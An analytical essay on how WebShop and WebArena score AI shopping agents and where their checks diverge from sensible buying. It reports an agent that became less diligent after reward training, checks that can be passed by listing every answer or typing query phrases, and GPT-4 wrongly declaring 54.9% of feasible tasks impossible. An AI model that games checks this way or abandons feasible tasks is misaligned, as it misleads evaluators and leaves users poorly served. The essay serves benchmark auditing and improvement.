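# Web shopping benchmarks for AI agents, and whether matching attributes amounts to sensible buying

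## How WebShop scores a purchase

WebShop is a simulated online store for training and testing shopping agents, the AI systems that search a store, compare products and buy one for someone. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out to combine two things that earlier test environments had not: the untidy language of real product pages, and a score that a program could compute without a person judging each purchase. The way they automated the score largely determines what it can and can't show about good buying.

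### The store and its requests

WebShop contains 1,181,436 products copied from Amazon, across fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Each has a title, a description and a price, and many have options, such as colour or size, that a buyer clicks on the product page. An agent moves between four kinds of page: a search box, a list of results, a product page and a page of further details. It types a query on the search page and can only click on the other pages. The search engine ranks products with BM25, a standard formula that favours products whose text shares words with the query, and shows the top 50, ten to a page. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode and gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1.

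A program computes the reward without human review, so it needs a description of every product prepared in advance. WebShop's designers took these descriptions from the sellers' text. For each category, they ranked the two-word phrases in titles and descriptions by TF-IDF, a score that favours phrases common in one text and rare in the rest. They read the top 200 and kept those that make sense as a property. For example, they kept "dry skin", since a cream can be good for dry skin, but dropped "oz ml" because it means nothing and "hair color" because it is not specific enough. This left a pool of 670 attributes. Each product has about three, and the agent never sees which ones.

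Attributes in WebShop are phrases that sellers use in their listings. A shoe counts as waterproof if the seller describes it that way, even if it leaks.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, wrote the requests. Each worker saw one product, called the target product, with its title, category, attributes and options, and wrote a command that would send a shopping agent to find it. The team told workers to describe the product faithfully but not to copy out the whole title. The team collected 12,087 requests, averaging about 16 words each.

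Each WebShop request began with a product, and a worker was paid 15 cents to make up a wish to go with it. An ordinary shopper starts with a need, puts some of it into words, and then looks for a product. Some WebShop requests do mention a purpose, such as a baby shower or a living room, but no real buyer had that purpose, so there was nobody to ask afterwards whether the purchase was any good.

*Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis by one of the people who built the store, illustrates the set-up with a folding desk. The listing has a price of $109, three colour options, and the hidden attributes "steel pipe", "no assembly" and "portable". The request is for a small portable folding desk that comes fully assembled. The agent's difficulty is with language, because it has to use the words "fully assembled" to find a listing that fits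 "no assembly" without ever being shown that attribute.

### The formula

When the agent clicks "Buy", the program computes:

> reward = type factor × (requested attributes that the product has + requested options that the agent chose + 1 if the price is at or below the ceiling) ÷ (number of attributes requested + number of options requested + 1)

The fraction counts the requirements that the purchase meets. Each attribute is worth one point, as is each option and the price ceiling, which is the highest price the request allows. An option earns its point only if the agent clicks it, so a shirt that comes in red gets nothing for red until the agent selects red. A price just above the ceiling earns no partial credit.

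Price therefore counts for less when a request includes more attributes and options. If the request has one attribute and no option, staying under the price ceiling is worth half of the marks. If it has three attributes and one option, staying under the same ceiling is worth a fifth, even though the buyer's finances are the same.

The type factor multiplies the whole fraction. It exists because attributes by themselves can't tell one kind of product from another. Yao and colleagues give the case of butter and plant-based meat, both of which may be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in a pack of two. To catch mix-ups of this sort, the program picks out the nouns in the title of the purchased product and in the title of the target, measures their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and also compares the categories of the two products. The factor then takes one of four values:

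- 0 when the titles have no noun in common
- 0.1 when the overlap is below 0.1
- 0.5 when the overlap is 0.2 or less and the categories do not match either
- 1 in every other case

The published formula reverses the condition for the 0.5 factor. It halves the mark when the title overlap is above 0.2 and the categories match. That can't be the intention, because the target product itself meets this condition, so an agent that bought exactly the right product would get half marks. In the environment's purchase logs, which break each reward into its parts, the factor instead falls to 0.5 for products with a low title overlap and no matching category (such as a pair of jeans with an overlap of exactly 0.2), while products that match well on both keep their full mark.

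The logs also show how rough a check the type factor is. A request for kosher gelato led to the purchase of a powder that stabilises home-made gelato. The powder is kosher and was under the price limit, but its title had almost nothing in common with the target product's, so the factor correctly cut the reward to 0.1. A request for a universal remote control with batteries included led to the purchase of a six-pack of under-cabinet lights, which come with a remote control and 18 batteries. The title overlap was 0.23, enough to avoid a cut, and the lights earned full marks.

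An agent's task score is its average reward over all requests, multiplied by 100. Its success rate is the share of requests on which the reward is exactly 1. An agent can succeed without finding the target product because, as Yao and colleagues point out, many shirts satisfy a request for a red shirt, and any of them can earn the full reward.

There is a decent case for a score this simple. The team wanted agents to learn from the reward as well as be graded by it, and each reinforcement-learning run took 100,000 training steps, so paying people to judge the outcomes would have been impractical. The search engine also returns the same results whenever a query is repeated, so other researchers can rerun an experiment and trust that a difference in score comes from the agent.

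### A pair of sneakers

One request from the paper is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have "puffy soles" and cost less than $90. WebShop awards one point each for two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so the denominator is 4. The table covers only purchases that are recognisably sneakers, so the type factor is 1.

| Purchase | Attributes (of 2) | Colour (of 1) | Price (of 1) | Reward |
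|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches, $35 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Everything matches, $89 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Everything matches, $91 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Everything matches, $900 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Not waterproof, otherwise matches, $35 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right in all but colour, $35 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither attribute, wrong colour, $60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The formula can give the same score to purchases that a buyer would judge very differently. Someone who wants shoes for wet weather and can spend about $90 would hardly notice the difference between $89 and $91, but would return a pair that lets the rain in. The formula deducts a quarter of the score for either the extra two dollars or the leak. It would also deduct a quarter for a price of $900, which for most people is a different kind of mistake.

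The request doesn't name a size, so the formula has no point for size, and a size 5 and a size 13 both earn 1.0. A human assistant would ask which size to buy, but WebShop has no action for asking a question. An agent can only type a query, open a product, pick an option, read more, page through results, go back, or buy. It is free to choose any detail the request leaves out.

### Price and quantity

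Someone reviewing the purchase would probably ask whether the price was reasonable, whether the amount was right, whether a different product would have done as well, and whether the product suited its purpose. The formula has a term for price but none designed for the other three questions, though options and the type factor relate to them.

Even the price term is weaker than it looks, because the ceiling isn't a real shopper's budget. Yao and colleagues define it only as a price higher than the target's. The workers were given only a title, a category, attributes and options. In the logs, nearly every request ends with the ceiling, in the same phrase and always as a multiple of ten dollars, which suggests that a program added it. The ceiling can also be far above the item's price, such as $50 for silver hairpins that cost $12.99 and $140 for a four-pack of deodorant that cost $34.72.

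The price ceiling is so loose that most purchases would earn the point for price even if the buyer didn't consider price. When the team tried 100 of the requests on the live Amazon site, the first search result was under the ceiling 90% of the time, and the choices of their best agent and the human shoppers always were. On eBay, the first result was under the ceiling only 67% of the time, but the rate for the agents and the human shoppers was again at or near 100%.

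Some prices in the store are probably placeholders. The logs show a small bag of popcorn, a tinted moisturiser, a clock radio, a dining set and a 20-pound sack of beans, each at exactly $100.0. The designers most likely used this figure wherever Amazon's page had yielded no price. For such products, the point for price depends on comparing the price limit with a placeholder, which is why the popcorn failed a $40 limit. If the target product's own price is a placeholder, the limit was set above that figure rather than a real price.

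Below the price ceiling, price doesn't affect the score. An agent gets no credit for finding the same shoe at $35 instead of $89, or for recognizing that an $89 pair would last three winters and a $35 pair one. A buyer could reasonably prefer either pair. The score doesn't show which one the agent would pick or whether it compared them.

WebShop handles quantity worse, because an agent cannot choose one. There is no basket, and "Buy" takes one unit of one listing and ends the episode. Amounts appear only where a seller has made pack size an option, and they are then matched as text, like a colour. This works well enough for a request for a six-pack of 12-ounce coffee creamers, since there is an option with that label. But when the request was for three tongue cleaners, buying a pack of three under the option "3 count (pack of 1)" lost the option point, presumably because the target's label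 was worded differently.

When a request does not specify an amount, WebShop accepts any amount. One logged request was for gluten-free dried coconut. The listing offered a single 12-ounce bag or a pack of 12, and the shopper bought the pack of 12 and received a reward of 1.0. Judging whether that was a sensible purchase would require the price per ounce or per bag, which usually can't be calculated in WebShop because prices are attached to products rather than options. For example, a page that lists a pair of trainers at "$54.95 to $89.0" still shows that range after the shopper has picked a size and a colour.

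### Substitutes, needs and the choice not to buy

A substitute is a different product that would serve the same purpose for the buyer. WebShop accepts a substitute only if its listing has the same attribute phrases and option labels as the target's, and either enough of the same nouns in the title or a matching category.

In one example from the logs, the request was for light blue women's shoes in size 10.5 with memory foam, under $60. The purchase was a pair of light blue women's walking sneakers in size 10.5, at $11.99. It earned every point for attributes, options and price, so the fraction came to 1. But its title shared only a sixth of its nouns with the target's and the categories did not match, so the type factor halved the reward. The sneakers appear to be what the buyer wanted. They lost marks because the two sellers had worded and categorized their listings differently.

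This and the under-cabinet lights suggest that the type factor errs in both directions because it measures how similar titles are. A title for lights can contain the words "remote" and "control", and a title for suitable shoes can use other words for shoes.

Fit to the buyer's need is even harder to judge, because the request is the only record of that need. The sneaker buyer wants to walk in the rain. The formula translates this fairly as "waterproof", but relies on the seller's claim that the shoes are. A careful human shopper would check the reviews, but the 2022 environment does not use customer reviews, and every product page in the logs shows a rating of "N.A." An agent would therefore have had little to check a seller's claims against, and it loses no points for not trying.

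An agent also earns no reward unless it buys something. This is consistent within the benchmark, where buying nothing is never the right answer because every request describes a product that the full store contains. But it means that a bad purchase never scores lower than no purchase. In the sneaker example, any shoe under $90 with a suitable title earns 0.25, even if it is the wrong colour, hard-soled and leaky. A real buyer would be worse off with that shoe than with nothing, because they would have to return it. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to learn when not to buy.

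### The results of 2022

The team tested its agents on 500 requests kept out of training. The agents used BERT and BART, language models that are tiny by present standards, so the figures are dated but still useful for seeing how the score behaves.

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the first search result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Agent trained on human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
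| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Average human workers | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

A rule that pastes the whole request into the search box, opens the first product and buys it without choosing any options earns nearly half of the available marks, even though fewer than one in ten of its purchases are fully right. This is because the task score gives partial credit. The success rate is stricter, and an agent with a task score in the forties may still rarely buy exactly what the request specified.

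The two rows for trained agents correspond to two stages of training. In the first, the team trained the agent to copy what people had typed and clicked. In the second, they let it practise and adjusted it towards behaviour that earned a higher reward. The second stage raised the task score by 2.5 points, but the success rate slipped slightly. The agent's marks for attributes, type and price rose, while its mark for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Its average visit shrank from 9.4 pages to 4.8, and it looked at fewer products and ran fewer searches. Yao and colleagues describe the agent as having become greedier and less exploratory, and a human shopper would call it less diligent. One natural reading is that most of the points come with the first plausible product, so comparing several and picking the right variant is slow work for a small gain.

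Human experts scored 73.9 on options, far better than the agents, and this was the largest gap between the two groups. The experts visited 11.3 pages on average. One expert opened the pages for several pillow covers and then went back to the first, a kind of comparison the agents rarely made.

The human figures measure how well people match product text to a request, not how sensibly they shop. The experts were the seven best of 13 workers whom the team had trained for the task. The team told them to score as high as they could, to look for options with the same wording as the request, and to disregard the product photo. In one example from the instructions, a pair of socks is plainly blue and ankle-length in the photo but does not count as a match because the text leaves this out. The experts' success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%, and the team attributed many of the human failures to impatience.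 The 59.6% figure is therefore roughly how often a practised person succeeds at this matching task.

To find out where the agents lost points, the team built a shopper that can see the hidden attributes and the reward function. It tries every product in the search results with every combination of options, then buys the one with the highest reward. Using the text of the request as its query, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the rule that buys the first result of the same search. With the experts' final queries, it succeeded 87.8% of the time. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in choosing among products the search had already found. Choosing here means maximising the reward, which is the same for the $35 sneakers and the $89 ones.

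The experiment on live websites gave similar figures. The team applied the formula by hand to the results of 100 requests. The agent with reinforcement learning scored 65.9 on Amazon and 62.3 on eBay, with success rates of 25% and 21%. People succeeded 65% of the time on Amazon and 40% on eBay. They took 815 seconds per request on average, while the agent took under eight. The interface intercepted the click on "Buy", so nothing was bought.

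These numbers may not be comparable with later ones, because the code that Yao and colleagues released loads only 1,000 products by default. A store of that size has far fewer products that nearly match a request than one with 1.18 million, so a WebShop score means little unless the reader knows which store the agent used.

### Limits that the designers named

The designers acknowledged several of these weaknesses. They conceded that some attributes, such as "easy to use", are too generic to be informative. Options can be too specific. One is labelled "d17(dedicated right, back)", and an agent can use such an unusual string to find the product while ignoring the rest of the request. It would then get full marks for a task closer to looking up a serial number than to shopping. The designers also noted that the attributes reflect the labellers' knowledge, that the products and language are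 American, and that the formula could be changed to give price or options more weight.

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, three members of the original team, soon returned to the problem in a workshop paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*. The first shortcoming it lists is that WebShop's reward doesn't match human evaluation faithfully enough. To address this, they wrote a new reward function that gives credit for synonyms and similar wording. They also concluded that, of the features the store lacked, customer reviews, similar products and answers to customers' questions would help people most with the task.

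## Does WebShop's score agree with people?

The original WebShop team checked the benchmark's reward by hand before anyone rewrote it. They scored a random 100 purchases by average workers and another 100 by experts. Yang says the aim was to find out how well the reward represents a person's judgment of whether a product satisfies the request. The team compared their scores with the program's only after they had finished, so the program's scores couldn't sway them.

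The scorers used the same formula as the program to mark the type, attributes, options and price of each purchase, but they matched words less strictly. The program requires the exact phrase, while the scorers also accepted synonyms and similar wording. If a request included "lightweight" and the listing had "easy carry", the scorers gave the point. For a request with two attributes, one option and a price ceiling, that point would raise the reward from 0.75 to 1. The scorers still gave no point for colour if a shopper picked blue when the request specified cyan and cyan was available.

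| Part of the score | Average workers, program | Average workers, by hand | Experts, program | Experts, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 95.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Type | 92.9 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Attributes | 71.7 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Options | 50.5 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 66.8 |
| Overall | 74.9 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 89.9 |

The correlation between the program's scores and the hand scores was 0.856 for average workers and 0.773 for experts, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell in proportion. For average workers, 87% of the program's scores were within 10% of the hand score.

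The 74.9 may be an error, because another table in Yang's thesis gives 72.4 as the program's score for average workers and 74.9 as their score under the later, more lenient reward. With either figure, hand scoring widens the experts' lead over average workers, from 6.6 points (using 74.9) or 9.1 (using 72.4) to 13.6. Exact matching lowered the experts' scores more, perhaps because they searched further and chose products whose sellers used different wording.

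### What the check could find

The scorers could add marks for a synonym but had no rule for taking marks away. Yang reports that the hand score was never below the program's, for any purchase or any part of the score, and concludes that the reward is a reasonably close lower bound on actual performance. But the procedure would have produced roughly that result anyway. The reward is a lower bound on the mark a more lenient reader would give under the same formula, rather than on actual performance.

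A person scoring by hand would also have had to give full marks to the 12 bags of dried coconut, and to $89 sneakers when an equally good pair costs $35. Nobody asked the scorers whether a purchase was wise, so the check could hardly have found one that scored well but was unwise.

Price is the clearest case. The program and the scorers gave identical marks for price because both compared it with the same ceiling. All 100 expert purchases came in under the ceiling, so the price term added a point to each and couldn't separate good purchases from bad ones. Only five in 100 of the average workers' purchases exceeded the ceiling.

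The check does suggest that exact word matching is a sizeable source of error by itself. The program's score and the hand score share the price term and every exact match, so they were bound to correlate to some degree, yet the correlation for experts was only 0.773.

People also made all 200 purchases. An agent trained on the reward may find ways to score well that no worker would try, and a check on human purchases wouldn't reveal them. To test for good buying, the team would have needed to show somebody who wanted the item the request, the price and a few rival products, and ask whether they would keep what was bought.

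### A reward that accepts synonyms

*Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* (Yang, Chen and Narasimhan) revises WebShop's reward but keeps the type factor, the price point and the denominator. The revised reward accepts synonyms and searches the whole listing for each attribute and option. If a shopper wants "organic" as an option, the agent can now earn the point even when the word appears only in the product's title.

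The revision raised the experts' overall score from 81.5 to 87.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the hand score of 89.9. Their attribute score rose from 78.1 to 85.2, and their option score from 56.1 to 64.9. Across the 200 purchases, the revised reward never exceeded the hand score. Yang attributes most of the remaining gap to numbers written in different forms ("three" and "3") and to words with more than one meaning, such as "blue", which can be a colour or a mood.

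This is an improvement, though the researchers tested it on the same purchases they had used to find what was wrong. A fresh sample, preferably of agents' purchases, would have been a harder test. A synonym list that mixes colours with moods could also give credit to the wrong product, even if that didn't happen here.

Later work still uses the idea. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a simulated store, bases its reward on WebShop's but uses fuzzy matching, which accepts nearly identical strings. If the program can't find an attribute in the product's list, it also looks in the title and description. The original exact-match reward is also still used, including in some of the 2026 results below.

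### What shoppers found missing

The researchers also asked 75 people to complete one WebShop task and then say whether it lacked any information that would have helped. Yang counts 53 mentions of customer ratings and reviews, 41 of similar products and 37 of frequently asked questions. If each person mentioned ratings and reviews at most once, about seven in ten wanted them.

Shoppers can use a list of similar products to compare prices and quality, and other customers' questions to judge whether a product suits a particular use. Neither version of the reward takes this information or reviews into account. The team added a reviews tab to the product pages, but an agent that reads there that a shoe leaks and chooses a more waterproof one gets no extra reward for doing so.

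The survey is weak evidence, because people answered after a single artificial task and it is easier to name a missing feature than to use it well. But unlike the scorers, who applied someone else's formula, the respondents could say what mattered to them.

### The case for attribute matching

A shopping agent must meet the stated requirements before anything else matters. Someone who asks for shoes in size 10.5 has no use for a size 8, however good the price. An agent that can't find the right size, colour and material isn't ready to judge value for money, and a low WebShop score reveals that failure at almost no cost.

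The team also found that, in 200 purchases, the program often gave lower marks than a person would have, but never higher ones. If an agent earns full marks, then, a user can be fairly confident that the listing matches the request.

A fixed rule also gives more consistent scores than people do. Two judges may disagree about the same pair of shoes, and one judge may rate them differently a week later.

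Respect for the buyer is another argument for WebShop's approach. A benchmark that judged whether purchases were "reasonable" would have to build somebody's view of thrift or quality into the score. WebShop scores the purchase against the request and otherwise leaves the choice open.

The argument about stated requirements is the most convincing, but each of these points needs qualifying. Repeatability depends on how researchers run the store. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) point out that the original code draws prices and price limits at random each time it starts, so the same purchase could earn the price point in one run and lose it in the next. They fixed the random seed and confirmed that replaying an agent's actions produced exactly the same pages.

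The score is strict only about the wording of attributes and options. It isn't strict about what the request leaves out, or about the type of product, as the under-cabinet lights show. Buyers also sometimes accept a substitute that lacks something they asked for, so not every stated requirement is necessary.

Leaving the choice open also means an agent that compares unit prices and reads reviews can score no higher than one that buys the first matching listing. This matters more as agents improve than it did in 2022, when the best agent failed on seven requests in ten and missed requirements were the obvious problem.

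### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report much higher success rates, under widely varying conditions. In *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4-Turbo a store of lessons from earlier attempts. They tested it on 100 requests used in two earlier papers, although they list 134 in their settings. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and memory, and tests the result on 100 sampled requests. *TAPO* (2026) covers small models trained by reinforcement learning in WebShop itself. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with prompting alone, copied from earlier papers.

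| Source | Shopper | Conditions | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Human experts | 500 test requests | 82.1 | 59.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo with stored lessons | 100 requests, 15 steps | 85.0 | 57% |
| *HarnessX* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 requests, best of two attempts | – | 60%, then 76% after tuning |
| *HarnessX* | GPT-5.4 | 100 requests, best of two attempts | – | 55%, then 73% after tuning |
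| *TAPO* | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained in WebShop | – | 77.9% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting alone | 42.5 | 35.9% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | GPT-4o | Prompting alone | 31.8 | 23.7% |
| Liao and Liang | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 requests, 100,000 products, 25 steps | – | 28% |
| Liao and Liang | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 requests, 100,000 products, 25 steps | – | 14% |

This table is not a reliable ranking. Liao and Liang drew their requests from the 1,021 that people had written for products in the smaller store, while *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses 128 held-out tasks. With only 100 requests, chance alone can move a success rate near 60% by almost ten points in either direction. Papers also reuse one another's scores, so the same number in several papers may come from a single experiment. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*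 (2026) takes most of its comparison scores from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, which is also a source for *Depth Before Breadth*.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o have lower task scores than the 2022 result for the rule that buys the first search result (45.6), even though they succeed far more often. On requests where it didn't get a full score, Gemini averaged only about 0.1, against 0.4 for the rule. A poor purchase usually scores more than 0.1, so many of these attempts probably ended without a purchase. Step limits can cause this. When Liao and Liang tried a limit of 15 steps, Llama ran out of steps in 80% of its attempts, and they raised the limit to 25.

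The software around a model also makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues' agent succeeded on 57% of requests with its stored lessons, while the same model succeeded on 37% with a standard prompting method. In *HarnessX*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 16 points without any change to the model. But HarnessX tuned its software on the same 100 requests used for the final score, and the 76% comes from its best round. It also counted a request as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, whereas a real buyer would have paid for both orders.

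### Passing the human score

Several of these success rates are above the experts' 59.6%. This most likely means that agents can now find a listing that matches a request, word for word, at least as often as trained workers could in 2022. That is a useful skill and a large improvement on 29%. But the comparison is loose, because the people and the agents had different sets of requests and sometimes worked in stores of different sizes.

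Exact matching also lowers the human score. Yang and colleagues' agent has a task score of 85.0, above the experts' 82.1 but below the 89.9 that experts received when people scored a sample of their purchases by hand. A fair comparison would need hand scores for the agent too. Those would presumably be higher than 85.0, but the agent may gain less than the experts did, because training on the exact-match reward teaches it to favour the exact words.

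The workers also earned 70 cents for each purchase they completed, spent none of their own money and never received the product, so an agent that beats them hasn't outdone people who buy for themselves.

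## WebArena's shopping tasks and the checks behind them

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a fuller shop than WebShop's, with a basket, customer reviews and an order history, and dropped partial credit. Their program compares the agent's answer, or the page or order it leaves behind, with a result the researchers set in advance.

### The shop and its customer

WebArena is a group of working websites that researchers can run on their own computers. They include a shop called OneStopShop, a back office for a shop's owner, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a map. OneStopShop sells about 90,000 products in more than 300 categories, and some of its data comes from WebShop's collection. It runs on Adobe Magento, software made for real online shops, so an agent can add products to a basket, a wish list or a comparison list. Researchers can reset the shop to its starting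 state after an agent changes it.

In OneStopShop, the agent works for a particular customer who is already logged in and has placed more than 35 orders in two years. It could in principle look up which size or brand the customer bought last time, as a good human assistant would.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks across all the sites by filling in 241 templates, so many tasks differ only in a product or a number. They sorted the tasks into three kinds: finding information, bringing up a page, and changing something on a site. The last kind covers account settings as well as purchases.

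Many of WebArena's shopping tasks, at least 55, can be completed without buying anything. Of the first 100 tasks in the file, 12 take place in OneStopShop, and all 12 are questions of fact. Six are about which reviewers made a certain remark, five are about how many orders the customer received and what they cost, and one is about the latest order. At least 43 other shopping tasks only require the agent to bring up a page, such as a category, a sorted list or a past order.

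In one review task, the agent must name any reviewers who call the price of a pair of wool slippers unfair. WebShop's shoppers wanted this kind of information, but the agent only has to report the names, not judge whether the slippers are worth the money.

### How the program marks a task

For a question of fact, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. The strictest requires identical text. A looser one requires the answer to contain the reference text, so an agent asked for a customer's name and email address passes if both appear in its reply. When an answer can take many forms, a model judge (a language model that grades answers, here GPT-4) decides whether it means the same as the reference and gives no credit for a partially correct answer.

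The researchers checked 40 of the model judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 39. In 49 of the 82 tasks that use the judge, the answer is a date or a length of time, and the model only has to recognise the same value in a different format. WebArena never uses it to assess whether a purchase was a good one.

For the other tasks, the program inspects the site. It retrieves content, such as the address of the page where the agent stopped, and searches it for required words. One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program opens the latest post, confirms that it is in the New York forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC".

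*Secure-CUA* (2026), a security paper that reuses WebArena's original checks, explains that a task can have several checks and the agent must pass all of them. The success rate is therefore the only score, and an agent that fails just one check scores the same as one that never attempts the task.

WebArena also has impossible tasks, 36 of them judging by the published success rates. One asks for OneStopShop's phone number, which the site doesn't give. The right response to these tasks is "N/A". Unlike WebShop, WebArena therefore rewards an agent for stopping, but only when the site lacks the information, permission or function required. An agent that declined to place an order because everything on offer was poor value would presumably fail.

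Giving up can also inflate a score. When GPT-4's prompt included the option to declare a task impossible, the model wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. It succeeded on 95 of all 812 tasks (11.7%), including 28 that it correctly declared impossible.

### Choosing a product

Some page-finding tasks come close to real shopping because the agent has to choose between products. The table shows the result the program accepts for several of these tasks.

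| Request | Accepted result |
|---|---|
| Best storage for 6, 11 or 23 Nintendo Switch game cards | The page of a case with 24 slots |
| Best storage for 31 or 40 game cards | The page of another, larger holder |
| Cheapest holder for at least 15 game cards | The page of the same larger holder |
| Cheapest shoe storage for at least 12 pairs | The page of an over-the-door organiser with 24 pockets |
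| Cheapest solid-state drive (SSD) of at least 1 TB | The page of a 2 TB external hard drive |
| Products that could relieve jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) | A page with the phrases "jaw bruxism" and "mouth guard" |

For a shopper with 23 game cards, the benchmark's accepted answer is a 24-slot case. A larger holder, which takes at least 40 cards, is the accepted answer to a request for the cheapest holder for at least 15 cards. The 24-slot case would also satisfy that request, so if the benchmark's answers are right, the larger holder costs no more. A buyer who expects to buy more games should then probably choose the larger holder, but an agent that did so would fail the 23-card task.

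The researchers may have preferred the smaller case because it is easier to carry. That is a sensible reason, but it isn't in the request, so the agent has to guess that "best" means the closest fit. This check handles quantity fairly well, since a case with too few slots fails. It doesn't cover price, it accepts no substitute, and the only part of the buyer's need it covers is the number of cards.

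Price matters much more in the request for shoe storage, because the agent has to find the cheapest suitable product, not just one below a price limit. Capacity is harder to judge, because 24 pockets hold 12 pairs only if each pocket takes one shoe. The organiser also needs a door to hang on. Someone storing shoes in an open hallway would have to pay more for a rack, which the program would mark as wrong.

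The request for a drive shows what can go wrong when only one product is accepted. The accepted listing's title includes "external hard drive" but not "SSD" or "solid state", though the details further down the page may include them. If they don't, the researchers accepted a product without the one feature the buyer named, and an agent that insisted on a solid-state drive would fail the task. The drive has twice the minimum capacity, which is fine if it is also the cheapest. But a careful buyer would read the reviews before trusting the cheapest drive with their files, and the program doesn't check whether the agent read any.

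The bruxism request starts from a need, but the program checks only for two phrases. A page of search results often repeats the query, so an agent might pass just by typing both phrases into the search box, without comparing mouth guards, considering their price or finding out whether they fit an adult.

### Placing an order

Other tasks end in a purchase, such as ordering the highest-rated product in a category within a budget, or reordering an item the customer had cancelled. Zhou and colleagues write that, for an order, the program verifies that the agent has placed it. Under the method they use for the forum post, the program would open the latest order and look for the expected product.

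In the first of these tasks, the budget is part of what the customer wants, so it is closer to a real limit than WebShop's price ceiling. Within the budget, though, only the rating counts, so the agent must sometimes make choices that many buyers would not. It must buy a $19 product rated 4.9 over a $5 product rated 4.8, and a product with a single five-star review over one that hundreds of people have rated at 4.8 on average.

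A check that only looks for words identifying the expected product will pass an order for ten units when the task asked for one, or an order that also includes an unwanted television. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a check on a site's final state cover the irrelevant parts as well as the relevant ones. For a shop, that would mean confirming the number of units and that the order contains nothing extra.

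A substitute fails, even with the same rating and a lower price, unless the researchers also listed it as acceptable. The request gives only a category, a budget and a rule for choosing, so the buyer's need doesn't affect the result.

Reordering a cancelled item suits this kind of check much better. The customer has already chosen the product, so the check can reasonably require the same one, and the old order shows how many they wanted. A person might still ask why the customer cancelled, or mention that the price had gone up. But an agent that repeats the old order has probably done what the customer would expect.

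### Adding pictures

*VisualWebArena* (2024) extends the approach to 910 tasks that all require a visual understanding of the page. They are set in a shop, a classified ads site and a forum. Its designers had in mind requests such as ordering a green polo shirt. The best agent at the time succeeded on 16.4% of tasks, and people on 88.7%.

Using images is a clear improvement on WebShop's reliance on text, because they show things that matter to a buyer and that sellers may leave out of the text, such as how bulky a bag looks. But recognising the right product in a photo is still matching it to the request, so an agent could identify the right polo shirt and still pay twice what a similar one costs.

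### What the audits found

WebArena's checks sometimes pass wrong answers and sometimes fail correct ones. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and concluded that WebArena overestimates performance by 5.2% because of faults in its text matching. According to their checklist, if an answer only has to contain the reference text, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, or even by writing that the correct one is "not" the answer.

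*WebArena Verified* is a corrected version of the benchmark. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, repaired checks that didn't fit their tasks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They also replaced loose text matching with comparisons based on the type of answer, such as a number or a date. On the one agent they tested, the new version reduced false negatives (correct results marked as wrong) by about 11%.

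ServiceNow, the software company behind the new version, illustrates the problem in its *v1.0.0 rc.1* documentation with a task that asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents disagreed about what a full address includes, so the new task asks for a name, a state and a postcode in separate fields. One agent had also made a real mistake by returning only the airport at Buffalo and leaving out the one at Niagara Falls. Separate fields make it easier to tell such a mistake from a difference in format.

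In the original version, an agent could open the right product page, fail to recognise it, run out of steps and still pass, because the program checked only the page address. In the corrected version, the agent must also state what kind of task it was doing and whether it succeeded. In the game-card case, this at least shows that the agent meant to choose the product.

The corrected version also has a new way of checking orders and other changes to a site. The program now examines the requests that the browser sent to the site, rather than the content of a page afterwards. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) objects that an agent would fail this check if it got the same result through the site's programming interface, because the check requires a specific request from a browser. The paper therefore kept the original checks on outcomes for many tasks. A customer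 would receive the same parcel either way, so the outcome is what matters to them.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings that varied the number of steps and the guidance it received. They then reviewed the attempts marked as failures by hand, using screenshots and site records, and found that 47 had succeeded. These made up about a fifth of the corrected total of successes. Common causes of the errors were strict format rules, site changes that the checking program missed, and agents that got the right result but ended the task incorrectly.

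Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their review could only raise a score. The hand-scoring of WebShop had a similar limit. We also can't simply subtract one kind of error from the other, because Zhu and colleagues' 5.2% and Gan and colleagues' 47 successes come from different agents and sets of tasks.

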